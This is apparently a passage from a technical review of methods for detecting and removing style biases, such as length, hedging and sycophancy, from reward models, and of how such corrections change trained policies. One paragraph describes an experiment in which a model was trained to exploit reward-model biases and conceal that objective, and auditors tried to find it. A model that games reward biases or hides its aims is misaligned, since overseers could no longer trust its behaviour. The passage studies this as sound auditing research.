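Here p·h measures how much of the style an answer has, and α sets the strength of the removal. With α = 1, the value in most of their experiments, no component remains along p. The method therefore subtracts more from a verbose answer than from a concise one, whereas SteerRM's comparison method subtracted the same vector from every answer. To remove several styles at once, they first make the directions perpendicular, because otherwise the projection would subtract any shared part twice.

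When the head is linear, projection is equivalent to editing its weights:

w·h′ = (w − α(w·p)p)·h

For example, if w is (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) and p is (1, 0, 0), full removal changes the weights to (0, 0.5, 0.5). The correction adds almost no compute, and it adds no reconstruction error because it doesn't use a dictionary.

### Length bias in both directions

The same formula cancels a negative weight on length as well as a positive one, which mattered when Fein and colleagues tested four recent reward models and an older one built from DeBERTa, a small language model from before the chatbot era. For each problem in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct answer and an incorrect one, averaging 171 and 184 words. It then expanded the correct answer to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect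 one equally often whether the correct answer is the original or the expanded version.

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually chose it when it was verbose, so its apparent accuracy came from favoring length. Several of the newer models did the opposite and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a verbose correct one. A length penalty would have made these models worse. Projection narrowed the accuracy gap between concise and verbose correct answers for both kinds of model, without lowering accuracy on the concise ones.

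The researchers derived the length direction from maths problems alone, so they also applied it to RewardBench 2. There, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model, but rose from 0.27 to 0.31 for a Skywork model built from Llama. They count the rise as a success because this model had penalised verbosity in maths. But its scores on RewardBench 2 already increased with length, so the correction moved the correlation further from zero. The correction could still be right if the longer answers there are better, but the correlation doesn't show whether they are. Average accuracy over the five models fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

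They also had the reward models choose the best of 64 answers to each problem. On GSM8K, the average absolute correlation between length and score within a problem fell from 0.076 to 0.007, while the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. For the open-ended prompts of AlpacaEval, they built new probes from similar prompts because the right direction depends on the kind of text. A probe for a named style takes little work to build, but it may need rebuilding for each new use.

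### Hedging, position and the biases that resist

To study hedging, Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five reward models preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, and hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. Projection reduced this penalty. After projection, the models still tended to prefer direct answers on questions they could rank correctly, but preferred hedged ones on questions they got wrong. Projection had evidently preserved some useful information about the models' own uncertainty.

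Too strong a removal can destroy that information. In another test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and recorded which label got the highest score. They then correlated that label with whether the model could pick out the correct answer. Higher is better:

| Reward model | No removal | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
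| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

The best strength varies between models, and every correlation in the last column is close to zero. The formula multiplies the head's weight along p by (1 − α), so setting α above 1 reverses a preference instead of removing it.

The reward models also preferred some positions in a list of options, by 2 to 28 percent, and projection significantly reduced this in three of the five models. Sycophancy was harder to correct. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model could answer, the model favoured the wrong answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases. Projection couldn't reduce this without side effects such as less agreement with users who were right. This makes sense because a probe for agreement captures what correct and incorrect agreement have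 in common.

Fein and colleagues also found that scores rise or fall with how typical an answer is of a particular language model's writing. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. They class this bias as resistant too, arguing that it mixes with content and comes from several sources that depend on the prompt. An SAE with separate features for agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false ones could in principle tell the two apart, which a single direction can't do. None of the studies described so far has found such a pair.

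### Supervised and ordinary features

The September 2026 paper *BiasReducer* directly compares ordinary SAE features with supervised ones. Its dictionary isn't a token-level one. The SAE receives one vector per preference pair, the chosen response's final activation minus the rejected one's, and learns to rebuild these differences. In the supervised version, the researchers reserve one feature for each of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. Three additions to the loss give these features their meanings:

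- **Natural differences.** The length feature, for example, should correlate with the difference in word count between the two responses, and more strongly than any other feature does.
- **Controlled rewrites.** The feature should rise when a rewrite lengthens a response and fall when a rewrite shortens it. Hedging is the exception and has no rewrites.
- **Rewriting artefacts.** One extra feature absorbs changes that all rewrites share, so that they don't end up in the named features.

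After training the ordinary SAE, the researchers matched each attribute to the feature that correlated with it best. On held-out pairs, these features had an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.55 for the supervised features. Squaring these averages gives about 7 and 30 percent of the variation, so even the supervised features are only moderately good detectors. The comparison also uses only one feature per attribute. An ordinary SAE may spread length over several features, and a combination of them could do better.

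The paper then uses the features to edit the reward heads of five models. One test is RM-Bench Hard. Another, Arena-StyleConflict, has 1,000 pairs from LMSYS Arena in which people preferred the shorter response although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. The third, JudgeBiasBench, tests superficial qualities such as an authoritative tone. With up to four edits per model, the average gains in accuracy, in points, were:

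| Features | Correlation with attribute | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.26 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| Supervised, without natural differences | 0.17 | 7.1 | 13.7 | 2.8 |
| Supervised, complete | 0.55 | 8.3 | 18.0 | 6.9 |

Supervision helped on average, but better detection did not always lead to better correction. The features in the middle row tracked their attributes less well than the ordinary SAE's did, yet editing with them worked better on all three benchmarks. Supervision also did worse in some cases. On one 3-billion-parameter model, a single edit raised Hard accuracy by 9.1 points with ordinary features and 4.0 with supervised ones.

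### Why a good detector can be a poor correction

The direction of the edit mattered more than the choice of features. Removing a feature's own dictionary direction, its decoder direction, from the head looks like the obvious way to remove the feature's influence. *BiasReducer* instead calculates a covariance direction, which records how each coordinate of the activation h varies with the feature's strength z across many responses:

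C = Cov(h, z)

w′ = w − λ((w·C) / (C·C))C

This is the earlier projection with C in place of p and λ in place of α. With the same supervised features and one edit per model, the two directions gave these average gains, in points:

| Direction | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Covariance | 6.2 | 15.7 | 6.0 |

At λ = 1, the new weights w′ are perpendicular to C, so the covariance between the new score and z, which equals w′·C, is zero. The score then has no linear relation to the feature. Removing the decoder direction guarantees this only if nothing else in the activation varies with the feature.

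For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for bold text and one for length. Each has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8 because answers with bold text tend to be long. The head's weights are (0.1, 0.5). The bold feature's decoder direction is (1, 0), but its covariance direction is (1, 0.8).

| Direction removed | New weights | Covariance of score with bold text | Effect of adding one unit of bold text alone |
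|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Decoder | (0, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Covariance | (−0.20, 0.26) | 0 | −0.20 |

The decoder edit leaves 80 percent of the association because most of it comes from length. The covariance edit removes all of it, but also halves the weight on length and makes the model penalise bold text in a matched pair. The decoder edit is therefore correct here under the matched-pair definition of style bias. If the second coordinate were completeness instead of length, the covariance edit would halve the reward for completeness, which people want.

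Two of the three benchmarks, RM-Bench Hard and Arena-StyleConflict, favour the covariance edit regardless. The worse answer in nearly every pair is the longer or more polished one, so a model that penalises polish gains accuracy. *BiasReducer* protects overall accuracy by rejecting edits that lower accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than two points, but this check can't show whether an edit removed a preference or reversed it. Accuracy on RM-Bench Easy or the score gaps in matched pairs would show this.

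One result suggests that the covariance directions mix several styles. For a Skywork model with 1.7 billion parameters, the method ranked sycophancy as the first attribute to correct on RM-Bench Hard, and correcting it alone raised accuracy by 4.4 points. RM-Bench varies length and Markdown, not agreement with the user, so the edit probably worked because the sycophancy direction also contained some length or formatting.

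The decoder edits may also have had little effect because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. A decoder direction can therefore account for very little of the head even if its feature is a good detector.

### Token-level dictionaries

These results apply only partly to the token-level dictionaries in SAFER and SteerRM. *BiasReducer* edits the head, after all the layers have run. If bold text has already led a middle layer to represent an answer as well organised, removing the bold direction at the head leaves that representation in place. Removing a bold feature at layer 3 changes the input to all later layers, including that middle layer.

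This may be why removing features along their decoder directions worked much better in SteerRM than here. However, the two studies used different reward models, and SteerRM's gain may include reconstruction error. The low correlation of 0.26 may not hold for token-level features, because they can respond to the double asterisk itself, whereas an SAE trained on final activations has only the model's summary of the whole answer.

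Correlated styles are also a problem for sparse features. Removing a bold feature at layer 3 doesn't remove length, which the model can compute from other tokens, so if bold answers tend to be longer, they could still score higher on average. To measure what remains, researchers could remove the feature, then check the score gap in matched pairs and the correlation between bold text and score on ordinary answers. If only the correlation remained, something other than bold text would be causing it.

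### Directions from the reward model's mistakes

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) chooses directions using pairs that a reward model gets wrong. Its benchmark has 1,203 pairs, mostly about law, policy and compliance. In the professional pairs, GPT-5-mini added one flaw to a good answer while keeping its length and structure. One kind of flaw is the removal of necessary caveats. One 3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the intact answer in only 21 percent of the pairs with this flaw. The flaws also change the content, so the benchmark tests more than style bias.

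For each kind of flaw that a reward model handles badly, Liu and colleagues take the training pairs that fool it and average the differences between the flawed and good answers' final activations. They then project the resulting three or four directions out of the model's head. On new pairs with the same kinds of flaw, average accuracy over eight reward models rose from 62.3 to 86.2 percent, compared with 69.6 percent for the better of two fine-tuning methods. They report a gain of 21.1 points, but their results for the individual models average 24.0. On other kinds of flaw, accuracy rose by one point on average but fell for three of the models.

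RM-Bench Hard accuracy rose from 56.4 to 61.7 percent, but half of that gain came from one model, and the researchers had considered RM-Bench results when they chose the strength of each edit. All eight strengths were above 1, so the edited heads penalise the flaw directions rather than just ignoring them. The model with the largest gain had a strength of 2.5, which turns a weight of 0.4 along such a direction into −0.6. As with the covariance edits, higher accuracy on Hard is weak evidence that an edit removed a bias.

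Liu and colleagues tested whether the flaw directions were mainly about style. As a general style direction, they used the difference in activations between the longest and shortest quarters of the good answers. The flaw directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with it. Removing only the style direction lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points, removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the complete flaw directions raised it by 16.7. They conclude that style and the other components interact.

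Accuracy could show this pattern without any interaction, because it depends only on which answer scores higher. Suppose style adds 0.4 to a flawed answer's score, other cues add 0.6, and the flaw subtracts 0.2, so the flawed answer leads by 0.8. Removing only style leaves it 0.4 ahead, and removing only the other cues leaves it 0.2 ahead, so neither edit changes the ranking. Removing both puts the good answer ahead by 0.2. Style contributes 0.4 even though removing it alone doesn't improve accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that style is unimportant. Measuring changes in the score gap instead of accuracy would show whether the cues interact.

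### General tests of SAE probes

Researchers have tested SAE probes much more thoroughly on ordinary language models than on reward models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a simple classifier on them. They compared it with five standard methods applied to the raw activations.

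When the method for each task was chosen by its performance on validation data, adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test result. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage when there were few examples, when one group was much larger than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

Part of the earlier enthusiasm for SAE probes may come from comparisons with weak baselines. When the SAE probe used only the last token, it outperformed the baselines on 2.2 percent of tasks. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave it each feature's maximum over all tokens, the figure rose to 19.6 percent, but the baselines still used only one token. After they gave the baselines a learned way of choosing tokens, the figure fell to 8.7 percent. The same caution applies to the study of unstable preferences, where SAE features easily beat averaged raw activations at detecting paraphrased pairs.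 A baseline with a learned way of choosing tokens might have closed much of that gap.

SAE features can also be narrower than they look. One feature identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but scored 0.64 on French translations because it wasn't active on the French phrase. A feature for Markdown bold could fail in the same way on bold text in HTML. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly reported that their SAE probes did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training examples. Partly for this reason, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

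*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers a possible explanation. On artificial data whose true features were known, three of four leading SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from directions that don't match the concepts behind them. Real activations may behave differently, but researchers can't check this directly because they have no list of the true features.

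### The case for individual neurons

In the autumn of 2026, several researchers argued that SAEs may be unnecessary because individual neurons are already interpretable. These neurons are the units inside a layer's feed-forward block, and each adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's running total. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7 percent have two related jobs. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the numbers depend on what counts as one job.

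The argument relies partly on what a neuron adds, as well as what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) describes a neuron that is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Similarly, a neuron that responds to recipes and installation guides could have a single function related to numbered lists. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

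It is less clear whether a small number of neurons can replace SAE features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from SAEs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, also found neurons sparse and easy to describe. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended this sparsity test to 23 models by measuring how many neurons each must keep per token to preserve its predictions. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A single score may therefore depend on a great many neurons, even if each has a clear meaning.

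For auditing reward models, neurons have two practical advantages over SAE features. They require no trained dictionary, and changing one neuron leaves the rest of the activation intact, so there is no reconstruction error. As detectors, though, they have the same weakness as SAE features: the neurons that Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose without labelled examples in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers.

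The closest test on reward models is CIRM, in which Shinoda and colleagues fix style-related neurons at their median values. It changed about 21,000 neurons in one reward model and 1,900 in the other, fewer than 2 percent in both. They emphasise that CIRM avoids the trade-offs of length corrections, but it also corrected very little. On RewardBench pairs where the better answer was shorter, the accuracy of the reward model FsfairX rose from 77.9 to 78.0 percent. A simple length penalty raised it to 85.1 percent but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on pairs where the better answer was longer.

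This is weak evidence against neurons in general, because CIRM selects them by their correlation with style at the last token. Many of the selected neurons may not affect the score, and CIRM may miss neurons that do affect it but are active only in the middle of an answer. A better test would select neurons by their measured effect on reward, using the attribution methods already applied to SAE features.

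### Biases nobody has named

All the methods that beat SAEs in these comparisons require researchers to specify what to look for. Fein and colleagues' method needs answers with and without the style, *BiasReducer* starts from seven attributes known from earlier research, and HARVE needs pairs with the flaw already inserted. These methods would probably have missed the penalty for web addresses that Riggs and Brinkmann found, and Community Alignment annotators' tendency to reject answers about sustainability, both of which SAEs revealed without anyone specifying them in advance.

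Simpler methods can sometimes lead to such discoveries too. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that separated human from ChatGPT texts in one dataset with an AUC of 0.82. The feature responded mainly to full stops, which led them to discover a flaw in the data. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. They then ran an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it was most active on punctuation, which would have led them to the same flaw.

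A reward model's head is already a classifier of this kind. An auditor could run the head over a large collection of text and read the passages with the highest scores. But the head is a single direction that combines everything the model rewards, so those passages might be accurate, polite, long and full of bold text at once. An SAE's dictionary can split such a mixture into parts of different importance, which Kantamneni and colleagues see as the main theoretical advantage of SAEs. Neurons offer another way to split it, and Shone and Dunlap report that comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with those of its base version helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Nobody has yet compared SAE features with neurons on a reward model.

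SAE features also don't learn labelling mistakes, because SAE training doesn't use labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical sentences that often disagreed with a standard grammar dataset. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and judged a quarter of the labels wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was much more accurate than a classifier trained on the dataset's labels, although the two did about equally well overall. Preference labels have a similar problem, since annotators may have rewarded style unintentionally. A probe trained on those labels to recognise good answers can learn the bias that the auditor is looking for, whereas the auditor can inspect a feature for bold text separately.

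## From reward scores to the behaviour of trained models

A corrected reward model can do better on a benchmark and still produce a worse chatbot when used for training. A benchmark compares a few fixed responses, while selecting responses or training a policy with the reward model favours whatever scores highest, including responses that are rare in the text researchers used to find features. Many studies of bias correction have also tested the resulting policies. These tests show how a correction changes a policy, but to link feature readings to behaviour, researchers must also predict that change from the readings.

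### Why benchmark accuracy is not the last test

Best-of-N sampling keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, while policy training makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting policy. With this penalty, the ideal trained policy writes each response with a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting policy) × e^(r/β)

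Suppose 1 percent of a policy's responses open with a compliment, and a compliment adds 2 points to the reward score. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a compliment by e^4, or about 55, and raises its share from 1 to 36 percent. If responses with a compliment always score highest, best-of-64 sampling selects one for 47 percent of prompts. An auditor who averaged a compliment feature over ordinary responses would get a value close to zero.

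A policy can also avoid learning a reward model's bias if it rarely produces the favoured feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Wang and others of a Skywork reward model that favours triple spaces between words. A policy that never writes triple spaces can't learn to write more of them, and the auditors caution that training might not pass on a reward model's biases.

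Benchmark accuracy partly predicts the results of training. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and others, who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and used each to select responses (best-of-N) and to train policies. To judge the results, they used the other reward models in turn as substitutes for people's true preferences. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the best-of-N results and 0.61 with the policy training results.

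Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of score differences. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving β. In the example above, it would raise the share of compliments from 36 to 97 percent.

### Training on BiasReducer's edited rewards

*BiasReducer* tested whether editing the reward head using supervised features changed what policies write. It trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Mistral-7B reward model, once with the original head and once with a head that combined up to four edits. The training method, GRPO, samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

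After 80 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 judged responses to 100 new prompts. It rated quality from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore superficial style, and separately flagged unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy.

| Policy | Reward used in training | Quality | Verbose | Sycophantic | Mean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (starting policy) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
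| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (starting policy) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Qwen's responses grew by 57 words and hardly improved with the original reward, but grew by only 11 words and improved more with the edited one. Llama's responses were equally good with both rewards, but the edited one left them shorter than before training. A reward that ignored length wouldn't necessarily shorten responses, so the edited head may penalise length slightly. This is possible because some of the method's edits go past the point where the preference disappears.

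With 100 prompts, the standard error of a difference in verbosity between two policies is about 7 points, so the drops of 16 and 15 points are fairly clear. The sycophancy results are based on only a handful of responses, and Qwen's fall from 8 to 4 percent could easily be due to chance. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

The best-of-N test isolates the edit better, since both heads scored the same candidates. The arrows run from the original head to the edited one:

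| Policy | N | Mean words | Verbose | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 246 → 221 | 65% → 55% | 4.84 → 4.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 253 → 220 | 64% → 55% | 4.82 → 4.85 |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 265 → 228 | 65% → 59% | 4.96 → 4.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 263 → 225 | 70% → 57% | 4.16 → 4.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 263 → 218 | 72% → 57% | 4.54 → 4.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 267 → 225 | 74% → 62% | 4.43 → 4.49 |

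The edited head always chose shorter responses of about the same quality. The paper doesn't give the candidates' average length, so it's unclear whether either head favoured long responses.

These results all come from one reward model, and it was a favourable case. Of the five reward models the team edited, it improved most on Arena-StyleConflict, from 20 to 56 percent, and the training prompts also came from Arena. A language model did all the judging. It was also asked to flag unsupported confidence, but the paper reports no results for this, which is unfortunate because confidence rose in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

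### How correcting one attribute can change another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias from a reward can redirect training towards other attributes, an effect they call reward bias substitution. The two main conditions for their argument are that style attributes correlate with one another and carry some information about quality, and that researchers check the correction on text that differs from what the trained policy writes.

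A small example based on their mathematics shows the mechanism. A reward gives a weight of 1 each to length, stated confidence and accuracy, all measured in standard deviations. In the starting policy's responses, length has a correlation of −0.4 with confidence, because longer answers hedge more, and 0.3 with accuracy. Confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. If the attributes follow a bell curve and β is 1, training shifts each attribute's average by the sum of its correlations with the rewarded attributes, counting 1 for itself:

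| Attribute | Shift when the reward includes length | Shift after removing length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9 | −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1 |
| Confidence | −0.4 + 1 = 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 | 1.0 |

The correction works as intended on length, but the policy becomes more confident and less accurate. The reward's weight on confidence did not change, but rewarding length had kept the policy's confidence lower, and the correction removed that effect.

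If the correlation between length and accuracy were −0.3 instead, the same correction would raise accuracy by 0.3. The reward model and the benchmark could be identical in both cases, with only the starting policy differing. Lamparth and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that no measurement on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if researchers know the true quality of every response in the set.

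The proof assumes that the fixed responses were not sampled from the starting policy. If they were, researchers can estimate what training will do by weighting each response by e^(r/β), although the estimate is poor when training favours responses that are rare in the sample.

The formal definition of substitution is broader than the name suggests, because it counts any change in another spurious attribute, including a decrease. In the proof's example of harmful substitution, both spurious attributes shrink while true quality falls. The theorem therefore establishes that benchmarks can miss harm, but not that reducing one bias usually increases another.

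Some attributes of real responses are correlated, so penalising one could favour another. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery in this setting.

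### A length penalty that hurt accuracy

To test the idea in training, Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model. They subtracted λ points from the score for every 100 tokens and trained four policies at each of three values of λ:

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
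| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of confidence as a sign of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

At λ = 8, the policies were more confident, less accurate on open questions and worse at signalling when they were right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. Sycophancy (last row) did not clearly change.

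The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and the rest from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues explain the result by noting that reward models penalise hedging, which takes up words. But they didn't test whether the reward model favoured confidence in these policies' responses, and shorter answers might be less accurate for other reasons.

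The strongest penalty also went well beyond removing the length bias. Unpenalised training had lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, partly because the training setup capped them at 256. With λ = 8, ten extra tokens lowered the score by 0.8 points, enough to reduce a response's chance of winning an even match from 50 to 31 percent, and responses ended up 22 tokens shorter than before training. The milder penalty returned responses to about their original length, and its drop in trivia accuracy was within the margin of error. The experiment is good evidence that a strong length penalty can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence that a penalty that only cancels the length bias does.

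### Correlations within and across prompts

A second experiment shows that a correction for length can reduce the correlation between length and score across all prompts but still fail when a reward model chooses among responses to the same prompt. Huang and others had proposed fitting a smooth curve of score against length and subtracting it from the score. Lamparth and colleagues applied this to five reward models, each choosing among 64 responses per prompt. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between length and score, pooled over all prompts, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and in one small Skywork model the within-prompt correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23.

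Best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt. Suppose requests for essays get long answers with high scores, and simple questions get short answers with low scores. Length and score then correlate across prompts even if length doesn't affect the score within each prompt. Subtracting the overall trend makes the corrected scores penalise length within prompts, where it had no effect before.

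The projection method from *One Bias After Another*, which Lamparth and Fein also worked on, did better here, bringing the within-prompt length correlation closer to zero in all five models. In length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval, the responses chosen after projection beat those chosen before it more than half the time for four models. For the fifth, they won only 46.2 percent of the time, so reducing the length correlation had made that model's choices worse.

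A lower reading on a length feature therefore doesn't show that style bias as a whole has fallen. An auditor who read only that feature on the λ = 8 policies would probably conclude that the correction had worked. A large dictionary could help, since researchers can read features for confidence, agreement and formatting at the same time. They would need to take those readings from the trained policy's own responses, compare them across responses to the same prompt, and check that the dictionary still reconstructs this new text well.

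### What the policy did before training

A policy can also have a style that its reward model favours even if the policy didn't learn that style from the reward. In the BiasReducer test, more than half of Qwen's responses were already verbose before training.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) traced sycophancy through the training of three open language models, using three benchmarks. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, each model had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy it would have after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. These models learned directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so the result doesn't measure the effect of reward models. It does show why any prediction about a policy needs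 the starting policy as a baseline.

Yang and colleagues also used an internal direction to look for the source of the model's sycophancy. They derived the direction from pairs of answers that agreed or disagreed with the user, and confirmed that adding or subtracting it changed how sycophantic the model was. They then measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. The highest-scoring datasets all came from supervised fine-tuning, which they treat as suggestive rather than as proof of cause. The work is still a partial precedent for using internal measurements on training data to anticipate behaviour.

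### Auditing a policy that learned to please reward models

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises an experiment from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. One team deliberately trained a language model to exploit known biases of reward models and to conceal this objective. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, audited the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of its training data. Several teams found the objective and the particular biases. Their success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

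The experiment shows that a policy can learn to please reward models as a general aim, and that auditors can sometimes discover this. But the researchers deliberately gave the policy this aim, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training on a biased reward would produce such an aim. Because the auditors studied the policy rather than a reward model, it also doesn't show whether features inside a reward model would have revealed the biases beforehand.

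Larger tests on policies give little reason to expect SAEs to make such audits easy. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an auditing agent various tools to investigate 56 models with hidden behaviours. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58 percent with the best tool, which used another model to generate varied prompts for the target to complete. SAE features provided little benefit, but the SAE tool read them on only 50 generic prompts, which may not have triggered the more specialised behaviours.

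### A test that would link readings to behaviour

A direct test would predict from a reward model's features which attributes will grow, then train policies and compare. It could work as follows:

1. **Prepare the reward models.** One team trains several from the same data and secretly adds a small share of pairs favouring a particular style to some of them. The 0.7 percent of bold pairs in Zhang and colleagues' experiment was enough to create a strong preference.
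2. **Make predictions.** A second team samples many responses per prompt from the starting policy, estimates how much each feature contributes to each score, and publishes a list of the attributes it expects to grow or shrink.
3. **Train the policies.** The teams train with the original reward, with the suspected features switched off, and with equally active random features switched off. They repeat each run with several random seeds and at least two starting policies.
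4. **Compare.** They measure every attribute on new prompts, along with accuracy on questions that have known answers.

The formula for the ideal policy suggests how to make the predictions. For small changes, an attribute a should grow by about

Cov(a, r) / β

where the covariance is between the attribute and the score, across responses to the same prompt. If feature f contributes e_f to the score, its share of the growth is Cov(a, e_f) / β. For example, if the bold features' contribution has a covariance of 0.2 with the number of bold phrases, and β is 0.1, they should add about two bold phrases per response.

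For an attribute that researchers already measure, such as the number of bold phrases, the formula also provides a demanding baseline, because they can calculate Cov(a, r) from the counts and reward scores without using features. This covariance already includes the effect of every feature, as well as any effects the dictionary doesn't capture, so features can't be expected to improve on it. Features could still help researchers find attributes that nobody thought to count and predict what will change when a feature is switched off.

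The study could test both uses of SAE features. To test whether they help find unknown attributes, a second team could read the highest-scoring responses without an SAE and publish its own list of attributes. The better list would be the one that predicted more of the growth after training. To test switching features off, the teams would compare the predicted difference between two policies with the actual difference. If bold text becomes more common after training on the original reward and on the reward with random features off, but not on the reward with the bold-text features off, then those features explain the policy's increased use of bold text.

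Predictions based on the starting policy's responses will probably miss attributes that rarely appear in them, such as the compliments described earlier. The teams could save the policy several times during training and repeat the predictions with responses from each version. If later predictions succeed where the early ones failed, the problem was the sample of responses rather than the features.

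To detect substitution, the teams should track at least length, confidence and sycophancy, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend, even if the list omits them. They should also report the spread of scores before and after switching features off, because a narrower spread can weaken training and be mistaken for reduced bias. Human judges should check some of the responses, since a language model used as a judge may share the reward model's biases.

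A small version of the study is affordable. Lamparth and colleagues trained each of their 12 policies on a single rented graphics card. They also surveyed 30 earlier papers on bias correction, and none reported enough about its policies to rule out substitution.
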